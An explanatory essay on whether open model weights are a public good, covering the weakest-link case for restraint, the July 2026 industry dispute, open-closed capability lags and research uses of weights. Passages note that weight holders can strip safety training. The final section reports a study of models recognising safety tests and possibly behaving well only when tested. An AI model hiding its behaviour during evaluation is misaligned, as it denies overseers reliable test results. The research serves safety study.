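# Open model weights as a public good: how counting the benefits changes the case for restraint and enforcement

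## The case for restraint and the reply that openness is a public good

Whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models is one of the main disputes in AI policy. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Weights are open when the developer has put them online for anyone to download, run and modify. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, places its newest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A model of that size needs specialised hardware, while small ones run on a personal device. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run either kind without needing anything more from the developer.

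The developer may withhold the rest, especially the training data and training code. A user can therefore study and alter a downloaded model but usually cannot rebuild it from scratch, so many people in the field avoid calling such models "open source". Open weights can also come with conditions. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, under a custom licence.

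The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send their requests there. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards when someone finds a hole in them, and withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights. People copy the files, pass them on, and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced the American company Anthropic to take its closed Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios recounts in *Anthropic's lonely island*. No order could have taken a model offline if its weights were already on thousands of private machines.

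Safeguards on open-weight models are also unreliable. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and AISI notes that someone who has the weights can often reverse them easily. Removing the safeguards is often unnecessary. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into an attack.

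### The shared-risk argument

Restraint is a developer's choice not to publish weights it could publish. The case for it builds on the fact that nobody can take weights back once they are released.

1. Release is irreversible. Once weights with a dangerous capability are public, their developer can neither take them back nor make the safeguards hold.
2. The most dangerous model that anyone has released sets the danger that everyone faces. An attacker needs only one model and will take the best on offer.
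3. The least restrained developer therefore sets everyone's protection.
4. A developer that holds back alone therefore buys little safety, since somebody else will publish something comparable.
5. Holding back together would buy a good deal, but each developer then needs assurance that the others are holding back as well, or else enforcement: outside pressure, by law, sanction or control of inputs, that makes them comply.

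Economists call this kind of situation a weakest link because everyone's protection depends on the party that does the least, just as a town's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch of its sea wall. Let *d*ᵢ be the danger of the most dangerous weights that developer *i* has published, or zero if it has published none. The shared danger is then *D* = max(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ). If one developer holds back, *D* falls only if that developer's model was the most dangerous, and then only to the level of the next most dangerous model.

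That drop is the marginal risk of the release, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. For example, UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, reached step 11. If Moonshot had kept K3 to itself, attackers would still have had GLM-5.2, so on this test the release added only the progress from step 11 to step 17.

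Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it can understate the risk of a series. Each release raises the baseline against which people judge the next one, so many releases that each seem to add little risk can together add a lot. This is a reason for developers to make release decisions jointly, and for more than one model at a time.

The formula is also too simple, because it implies that a second release adds nothing unless it outperforms the first. A weaker model may still matter because it is cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long run on the same simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

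Supporters of open weights often accept the weakest-link step but draw the opposite conclusion. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees that a downloaded model has no kill switch and that users can often strip its guardrails. But he argues that if the United States gave up open weights, Chinese models would keep spreading in other countries, and malicious actors anywhere could download them. He would prefer that American developers release safer ones. In his view, restraint by the United States alone would do little for safety and would give up influence over which models the rest of the world runs.

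### The premise that the reply denies

The first four steps can all be true even if no one ought to hold back. They describe how danger spreads but leave out a release's other effects on other people. Let *H* be the harm that a release adds for everyone except its developer, and *B* the good it adds for the same people. Joint restraint leaves them better off only if *H* is greater than *B*. The shared-risk argument depends on this condition but usually includes no support for it, because it leaves out *B*.

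The public-good argument holds that releasing weights benefits everyone on balance, so restraint withholds something of value. A public good is, roughly, something that people can use without using it up and that nobody can practically keep from others. Even AISI, whose job is to look for dangers, recognizes real benefits, including private hosting that sends no data back to the provider, adaptation to particular tasks, running costs no higher than the price of computing, and safety research that requires the weights themselves, some of which AISI's own staff do.

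Another benefit of open weights is a base to build on that the provider cannot change or discontinue. Irreversibility, which is an argument for restraint, is an advantage here. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a model may value the fact that nobody can switch the model off, and customers of Fable and Mythos would have learned to value this during three weeks without those models.

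Irreversibility still favours caution in one respect, because a developer that waits can publish later but cannot withdraw weights it has already published. When nobody yet knows whether *H* or *B* is larger, and a few months of testing would help to settle it, a developer that waits and turns out to be wrong can correct the mistake. The strength of this argument depends on how much other people lose during the delay, and the public-good side believes they lose a lot.

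*H* and *B* also need not grow at the same rate as models improve. A weak model can do much good and almost no harm, while a stronger one may do more good but enough harm to outweigh it. So each argument could be right about some models and wrong about others. In the summer of 2026, the two sides came closer to agreeing on this than their tone would suggest.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. The model nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of their price. Semafor reported that even before the launch, the White House had not ruled out action on open models. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again weighing limits on Chinese models. Ideas circulated the year before had included trade blacklisting and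 security advisories. Officials wary of stifling innovation had blocked those earlier plans, but some of those officials had since left the government.

The administration did not criticize openness itself. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, praised the open ecosystem the same week he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through large-scale covert distillation (training its own model on Fable's outputs). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for such conduct.

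On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Much of their argument is economic. They say open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Many firms can then compete, in applications and cloud services as well as in models, and customers avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories also argue that openness can improve safety, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and a wide community can find and fix faults that a closed developer might miss or hide. They warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in few hands.

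The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers have no control over weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They thus accept the first premise of the shared-risk argument but deny that prohibition follows. They want protections based on demonstrated harms, with no presumption that closed systems are safer.

Google and OpenAI, which were not on the original list, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, not including Anthropic.

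Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's answer on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. He argued that banning American firms from using Chinese models would address neither of the two dangers that worry him. The first is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States has. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. The second is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that do not reliably do what their makers intend. He thinks open weights may carry more of this second risk than closed ones, because it is harder to maintain guardrails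 on them, monitor their use or recall them, but that law-abiding American companies are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party agreeing to it. This is the weakest-link argument again, because testing can't protect anyone from the model of a capable developer that skips it.

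Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it could help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence takes years to put in place. He wants the matter decided case by case through testing.

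This leaves a narrower disagreement than the headlines suggested. Both sides regard a harmless open model as a public good, and both accept that nobody can take a harmful one back. The signatories think a government should leave a release alone until someone can point to a demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants a capable model to pass tests before release. The letter's position is much harder to defend for a capability whose first demonstrated harm might be an epidemic than for one that would do limited damage people can learn from. Amodei's position also has a gap, because he does not say how much danger a test must find before a model stops being a public good, or whether large benefits could ever outweigh some danger.

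The White House postponed the bans it was considering and turned towards making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in early August the administration settled on a framework for voluntary government review of closed models before release, but excluded open models and had not resolved what to do about Chinese ones.

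### Who stood to gain

Both camps had money at stake. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Many of them sell the chips, servers, cloud space or business software that people need to run somebody else's model. A free model raises demand for all of these, a point Shepard (2026) made about Nvidia's chips.

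Closed developers have the opposite incentives. A customer who switches to Kimi stops paying Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies were planning to go public. Axios reported that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting "the government to eliminate their open-source competition". According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. This is compatible with Amodei's statement that Anthropic never sought a ban on open weights, since restricting Chinese companies doesn't require banning open models, but the two policies are similar enough to explain the suspicion. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

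The later signatures complicate this picture somewhat, because Google and OpenAI still depend on selling closed models. Fortune (2026) asked whether the big companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine. It may have been, or they may have found signing easier than holding out with Anthropic.

Such motives are a reason to discount companies' self-serving claims and give more weight to their concessions. The letter's signatories had nothing to gain by admitting that released weights are beyond anyone's control. Amodei rejected a ban even though he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. But his alternatives, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would also give Anthropic some advantage, because both would slow the Chinese developers who make most of the leading open models.

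### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of one developer withholding its weights depends on how soon another publishes the weights of a comparable model. For the closed American developers, the lag between a closed model and the first open one to match it measures this fairly directly.

AISI measured the lag for cyber capabilities in July 2026 by matching each leading open model to a closed one that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open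 models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. When a model stalls on the network, the results also don't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

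A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in what models can do. In the July tests, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of the attacker's choice. UK AISI and CAISI found that the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

By the end of the year open models had gained much of that ground. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Moonshot's next model, with weights public since November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI concludes that the gap, here about five months, has broadly held, but open models are now more capable. In the spring of 2026 closed models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability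 that AISI had ever recorded, and in July it would not predict whether open models would repeat them. By November anyone could download a model comparable to a closed one released after those jumps.

General capability shows a similar or shorter lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a single index of model performance and counts the days between each open release and the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears and then drops; none had appeared by 3 December, when it stood at 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

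The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions, as one would expect if some developers tune their models to the public tests. AsiaOne reported that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it, which may explain more simply why the model lags further on cyber tasks than on Raschka's general index. All of these figures count from the day a closed model went on sale, and Raschka points out that the labs may have had equally good models in private before then.

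Applied to the shared-risk argument, these numbers mean that closed developers who never publish their weights delay the general spread of a given capability by two to ten months, with four to seven the best estimate for cyber. The leading open developer would cause an even shorter delay by withholding its weights alone. Had Moonshot kept back Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on Raschka's index, the world would still have had Ergo, at 323, within four weeks. Both delays could change. In his answer for Anthropic, Amodei credits distillation with bringing Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, part of the lag depends on how freely developers can train on one another's outputs.

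## What it means to call open weights a public good

Amodei's description of harmless open models as "a public good" can mean two things. In everyday speech, a public good is something that benefits the public. Economists use the term for a type of good, which may benefit the public, harm it, or do both.

### The economist's definition

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if someone can stop others from using it. A public good is neither. Paul Samuelson supplied the first half of this definition in 1954 and Richard Musgrave the second in 1959, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* recounts. Combining the two properties gives four types of good:

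| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: food, a computer chip | Club good: a cinema showing, a subscription to a closed model |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: fish in the sea | Public good: national defence, a published scientific idea |

A closed model is a club good because the provider can exclude anyone, and serving one more customer doesn't reduce what the others get until the provider's machines are full. Moonshot, which also sells access to Kimi K3 as a service, reached that limit within days of the launch and had to pause new subscriptions, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

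Since everyone shares the same unit of a public good, its value to society is the sum of its values to each person. Samuelson's condition for supplying the right amount is

Σ MRSᵢ = MRT.

MRSᵢ, the marginal rate of substitution, is the quantity of ordinary goods that person *i* would give up for one more unit of the public good. MRT, the marginal rate of transformation, is the quantity that the economy must give up to produce that unit. The lecture notes *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) derive the condition by making one person as well off as possible while holding a second person's well-being fixed. The two people divide the ordinary goods between them, but both enjoy the whole of the public good, so the condition sets the sum of their MRSs equal to the MRT.

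For a project that either happens or doesn't, such as a release, the condition becomes Σ *b*ᵢ > *c*, where *b*ᵢ is the benefit to person *i* and *c* is the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people, Bob and Sally. It is worth building because their combined benefit of 200 exceeds the cost. If they split the cost evenly, each gains 25. But if Bob pays alone, he loses 50, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station isn't built. This free-rider problem is why economists expect markets to supply too little of a public good.

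Training a model and publishing its weights are separate decisions with very different costs. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing used to train Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B. Publishing a finished model costs the developer almost nothing except lost sales, and much of that money stays with its customers. So the social case for publishing it depends mostly on whether the benefits to other people exceed the harms. If nobody has trained the model yet, someone must also be willing to pay for the training.

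### How well open weights fit

Open weights are non-rival because one person's download doesn't leave less for anyone else. Copying is close to free, even for a model like Kimi K3, whose files take up about 1.56 terabytes according to the chip maker AMD (2026). Weights are also hard to keep from anyone once copies have spread, though the law can still exclude some users. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, modify and resell the model, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt.

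That exclusion works only on those who respect licences, so it will lead a large cloud company to negotiate with Moonshot but won't stop a criminal gang. A restrictive licence can therefore withhold part of the benefit of a release while doing very little to reduce the harm.

Running the model, however, takes chips, memory and skill, all of which are private goods. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, to run K3 efficiently, but it can run on fewer. AMD loaded the model on eight of its own accelerators, each with 288 gibibytes of memory, and checked that it ran correctly on 1,319 test questions, but made no claims about speed. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, for each piece of text, but different pieces need different experts, so all 896 must stay in memory. A company or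 a well-funded laboratory might buy or rent eight such accelerators, but hardly any household could.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) conclude in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that weights alone are "inert" for most people, and call frontier models impure public goods. They compare them to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide. An older comparison is the lighthouse, which counts as a public good even though only people with boats can use it. Open weights can reasonably be called either a public good or an impure one. Needing hardware to run them doesn't make them harder to copy, but it does mean that fewer people benefit from them directly.

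Most people who gain from a large open model do so indirectly, through companies that host it. Publishing the weights lets many companies host the same model, so none can charge much more than its running costs without losing customers to another. Taboga makes this point about DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025 whose price depended on the cost of renting accelerators rather than on one seller's decision. Each hosted service is a club good, but competition keeps its price low. Moonshot's licence for K3 weakens this effect by giving Moonshot a say over its largest potential competitors.

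Most buyers can't run open weights themselves, but they can pay a hosting company to do it, and there is some evidence that many do. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many providers, the share of traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even though traffic to those models grew nearly fortyfold. Some of the remaining traffic goes to other closed models, and people who use OpenRouter can switch models more easily than most. Even so, the shift is hard to reconcile with Taboga's remark that weights are an input most buyers "cannot use".

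### A type of good and a verdict on it

Suppose a laboratory publishes the genome of a dangerous virus. One person can read the file without using it up, and nobody can recall it. It therefore meets the economist's definition of a public good, just as a genome published to help vaccine makers does, and the two may well be the same genome. James Buchanan's definition in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, on Econlib, allows for harmful public goods by including people's "enjoyment (positive or negative)" of them. Economists often call a public good with negative effects a public bad.

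A single release of weights can produce both a public good and a public bad. Suppose a new open model gives 1,000 small firms a benefit worth 5 each, and criminals use it to do 400 of damage to each of 10 other firms. The sum is 5,000 − 4,000 = 1,000, so publication meets Samuelson's condition if it costs less than that. If the damage rises to 600 per victim, the sum falls to −1,000, even though the weights are just as non-rival and non-excludable as before. Even when the sum is positive, the ten victims are worse off unless somebody compensates them, and nobody has set up a way for the users of an open model to do so.

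Nobody can opt out of a pure public good such as national defence. Anyone can choose not to use an open model, but they can't opt out of the risk that someone else will use it to attack them. In this respect, the harm from a dangerous release fits the textbook definition better than the benefit does.

Amodei's sentence combines the two meanings. His reason was that open models cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them, which describes the type of good. But he praised only models without dangerous capabilities, which is a judgment about whether the models are beneficial. That limit makes sense for such a judgment, but a dangerous open model is still a public good in the economist's sense.

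Researchers can also mix up the two meanings. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents a "Public Goods Index" that averages three scores between 0 and 1, for spare capacity, ease of access and net effect on other people. Meta's open Llama came first with 0.77, and ChatGPT came last with 0.38. But an open model with ample capacity and the worst possible effect on other people would score (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, more than the 0.54 for Anthropic's Claude. An index like this can measure how open a model is, but not whether its openness does any good.

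Their theoretical result, that firms open their models less than would be best for society, has a related weakness. In the theoretical model, openness increases the benefits to outsiders, while harm to outsiders depends on usage, market share and the firm's spending on safety. Openness does no direct harm by assumption, so it is not surprising that the result favours more of it. People who make the shared-risk argument reject that assumption.

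### Three ways in which contributions add up

Samuelson's condition adds up what people get out of a public good. Economists also need to know how people's efforts combine to produce it. They usually assume that the efforts add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other possibilities. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city's defences. Suppose three builders put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9.

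- **Sum.** If one wall's strength depends on all the work that goes into it, the city gets 2 + 5 + 9 = 16. One more unit of effort from any builder raises the total to 17.
- **Weakest link.** If each builder has a stretch of the wall and the enemy comes over the lowest one, the city gets min(2, 5, 9) = 2. Only the least active builder can improve matters.
- **Best shot.** If each builder puts up a separate wall and only the highest counts, the city gets max(2, 5, 9) = 9. The other two have wasted their effort.

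These rules change the temptation to leave the work to others. Under the weakest-link rule, a builder who slacks also lowers the protection of his own house, and Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall is then smaller than when contributions are added together. Under the best-shot rule, anyone who expects someone else to build a higher wall has no reason to build, and the shortfall is larger. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

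Less free riding does not guarantee a good outcome. Varian points out that under the weakest-link rule many outcomes are stable, including one in which nobody does anything, because no builder gains by raising only his own stretch. Joint restraint is difficult for the same reason. The benefits of open weights mostly follow the other two rules, and how much is lost when a single developer holds back depends on which of the two applies.

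### Which benefits need one good model and which need many

The following sorting is an analysis and not a measured result, and people could reasonably dispute parts of it.

For research on capable models, open weights are close to a best-shot public good, meaning that the benefit depends mostly on the best model available. A scientist who wants to examine or alter a model's internals needs one that is good enough and open, and thousands of scientists can use the same one. If the world has open models of quality 6, 8 and 10, losing the 8 would do little harm to this research, and losing the 10 would only lower the best available quality to 8.

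The history of Llama gives this some support. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, combined publication records with data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that research activity among people working on language models rose significantly after Meta released the first Llama.

There are two reasons to doubt the best-shot classification. Scientists may need several different models to check whether a result is general or peculiar to one of them, which makes variety valuable in itself. And the best model for a user is often the best one their hardware can run. In May 2025, according to Tan and colleagues, people were downloading Llama 3.1-8B, a small member of its family, about 6 million times a month, and Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit EleutherAI, 900,000 times. Usage is concentrated, as one would expect of a best-shot good, but on a model far smaller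 than Meta's largest. It would be more accurate to say that research has several best-shot contests, one for each size of machine.

Competition is closer to a sum, because each additional supplier gives customers another option and puts some pressure on prices. The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 fits this. Taboga found that between 15 and 17 July 2026 the shares of two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%, while Nvidia's fell by less than 5%. Investors seem to have seen the launch mainly as adding another strong competitor. The evidence is only suggestive, because an earnings season, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran all overlapped with those three days. The gain from competition also shrinks as suppliers multiply, so the tenth supplier of near-identical models will lower prices much less than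 the second did.

The benefits of language coverage add up more simply. If a Swedish model is worth 3 to its users and a Swahili model is worth 4 to its users, together they are worth 7. Sweden's publicly backed GPT-SW3, which Tan and colleagues describe, began as a response to ChatGPT's poor Swedish. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, argues that open weights can help communities too small for large companies to serve profitably. However, one very good model might learn every language well enough, which would make coverage a best-shot good too. That depends on whether developers include the smaller languages.

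Trusted origin also resembles a sum, at least across groups of users who trust different developers. Amazon's Ergo scored slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the general index described earlier, so it added nothing under a strict best-shot rule, but it may have added a great deal for a public authority that refuses to run a Chinese model. How much of this distrust is justified depends on its grounds. Taboga cites Chinese laws that oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence. This is a serious concern for anyone who sends data to a Chinese service, but a much smaller one for someone who runs the weights on a private machine. Any censorship built into the weights, however, would still affect private users.

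If one developer withholds a model, little is lost when the benefit is "best shot", meaning it depends only on the best open model available, and another open model is nearly as good, but somebody loses out when each model adds to the total benefit. Supporters of openness therefore have a stronger case against broad limits when they appeal to competition, languages and trust than when they appeal to research alone. However, small models can provide much of the language coverage and some of the competition, and hardly anyone wants to restrict those.

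### Who pays for the good

Volunteers wrote much of the world's free software, but few of them can afford to train a large model. Open weights "are not a volunteer commons", as Taboga puts it. Companies spend heavily on them and publish them for strategic reasons. One reason is that free models create demand for chips and cloud space. A newcomer may also publish to win users and set technical standards before its rivals do. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the heading "strategic market openness" for both commercial motives and non-commercial ones, such as those of the academic project that built the open model BLOOM.

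Habibi treats the decision to publish weights as a trade-off between growth and immediate income. A firm that publishes gets free improvements from outsiders and can build the better model into its own products, while a firm that keeps its model closed can charge for access. A small firm with few products gains little from the improvements and prefers the income. A firm that owned nearly all the products where a model could be useful would hardly need outside help. Firms in between gain the most from publishing. He argues that even the technology giants are in this middle group, because language models have so many uses.

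His data on major releases also suggest this. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers. But developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish when their model led the best existing open model by 10 points on a 100-point quality scale. Commercial motives to publish are thus weakest for the models that would add most to what is already open. Since research depends mainly on the best open model, free riding should also do the most damage there.

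The motives for releasing weights can also fade. On Zhang and Zhang's index, which has its faults, OpenAI fell from 0.86 when it published GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 when it sold access to GPT-4 in 2023. Tan and colleagues warn that companies like Meta can stop releasing models or tighten their licences whenever they wish. Nobody can take back the old weights, but they become outdated, so the public good depends on a continuing supply of new ones.

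None of this shows that firms publish too few weights. A firm publishes when doing so is profitable, and it has little reason to count *B*, the benefit to everyone else, or *H*, the harm. If *B* is larger than *H*, some releases that would leave people better off will never happen. If *H* is larger, the weights are on balance a public bad, and firms will make some releases they shouldn't. The standard theory of public goods supports subsidies in the first case and restraint in the second.

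Tan and colleagues assume the first case and propose what they call public AI. Governments would pay for running, adapting and deploying open models as well as for training them, and universities, national laboratories or other accountable institutions would maintain the models. Private developers would commit to openness and safety. Existing efforts include Sweden's language model and public computing programmes in Canada and New York State. There are also proposals for joint bodies modelled on Airbus or on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

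Some critics object that companies already offer cheap models. Advocates of public AI reply that this access is insecure because a company can revoke it. Other critics say public projects are slow and open to capture by special interests, and advocates respond that public institutions produced GPS and the internet. Funding is a harder problem. According to NTIA, the planned American research resource for AI would cost $2.6 billion over six years, while Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024.

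How the benefits add up suggests how to divide such money. One jointly funded research model could serve scientists in every participating country, while ten similar national models would mostly duplicate each other. Separate national projects make more sense when countries want a model that works well in their own languages or comes from a source they trust, and these projects can be smaller and cheaper. A public developer would also have a reason to weigh *H* against *B* before publishing, since both would fall on the people who pay for it. If it judged a model too dangerous to publish, it could still host the model and offer access at low cost. This would meet much of the proposal's aim of wider access but leave users dependent on the host.

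## Access to weights for safety research

Safety research differs from the other benefits of open weights because it can reduce the danger that advocates of restraint worry about. If open models help people find out why AI systems misbehave and how to prevent it, a developer that withholds its weights for safety also gives up some improvements in safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets out the usual case for how open weights help research. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behavior, repeat published experiments and look inside the model, and groups with little money can build on systems they could never have afforded to train.

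The argument needs four premises.

1. Some safety research requires a model's weights.
2. People outside the leading developers do a valuable share of that research.
3. Closed developers will not give those people equivalent access.
4. What researchers learn from open models also holds for the models that matter most.

It is fairly easy to show that some research needs weights, and much harder to show that the findings carry over to other models.

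### What researchers can do with weights

Customers usually reach a closed model through an API, a connection that lets their own programs send it text and receive its replies. With an API, a researcher can send a model thousands of questions and study the answers. A researcher who has the weights can also examine its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces and the next layer takes as input.

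Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use. They record the activations *h* for a few hundred conversations of each kind and fit a linear probe, a formula *w*·*h* + *b* that should be positive for tests and negative for ordinary use. If the probe also sorts new conversations correctly, the activations contain the distinction, even if the model's answers never show it. The researcher can then steer the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations as it runs, and see whether its behaviour changes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model whose internal states outsiders can access.

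A researcher with the weights can also train variants that differ in a single respect. For example, they can fine-tune one copy of a model (train it a little further) on good answers and another on bad answers to the same tasks, saving the weights every few steps to see when the copies' behaviour diverges.

Weights also stay the same for as long as somebody keeps the files, so another group can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. A company can change or retire a closed model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1, and 11 December for o3 and the first GPT-5. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most researchers will be unable to check old results on those models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warned that most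 developers changed their models too opaquely for research to be reproducible.

Researchers can't answer every question with the weights alone. To learn how particular training data shaped a model, they often need the data itself or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved earlier in training. Many developers of open models publish neither.

### How researchers use open and closed models

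*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what researchers do with weights. It covers eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, and reviews up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, including a few duplicates, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. Many of those 258 papers did several of the following things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

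| Use | What researchers did | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapted a model to a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Analysed weights, activations or other internals | 27% |
| Compression | Made a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Changed a model in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Broadened a model's knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% |
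| Combination | Merged models or parts of them | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Tested models on different devices | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models. The 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 all studied the model's outputs in response to prompts, and none fine-tuned it. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the company's API. As of June 2025, that API accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, offered three training methods and a handful of settings, and gave no access to the model's internals. They concluded that most papers that fine-tuned or examined open models could not have done the same work through the API.

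This is good evidence that weights permit kinds of research that an API does not. It can't show what proportion of all research needs weights, because the team excluded papers that only prompted an open model. The study also isn't specifically about safety research. Its sample includes efforts to teach Llama-2 Chinese and to shrink models to run on mobile phones. The category closest to safety is examination, which covers most work on interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs).

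### Three findings from 2026

A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to distinguish test conversations from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

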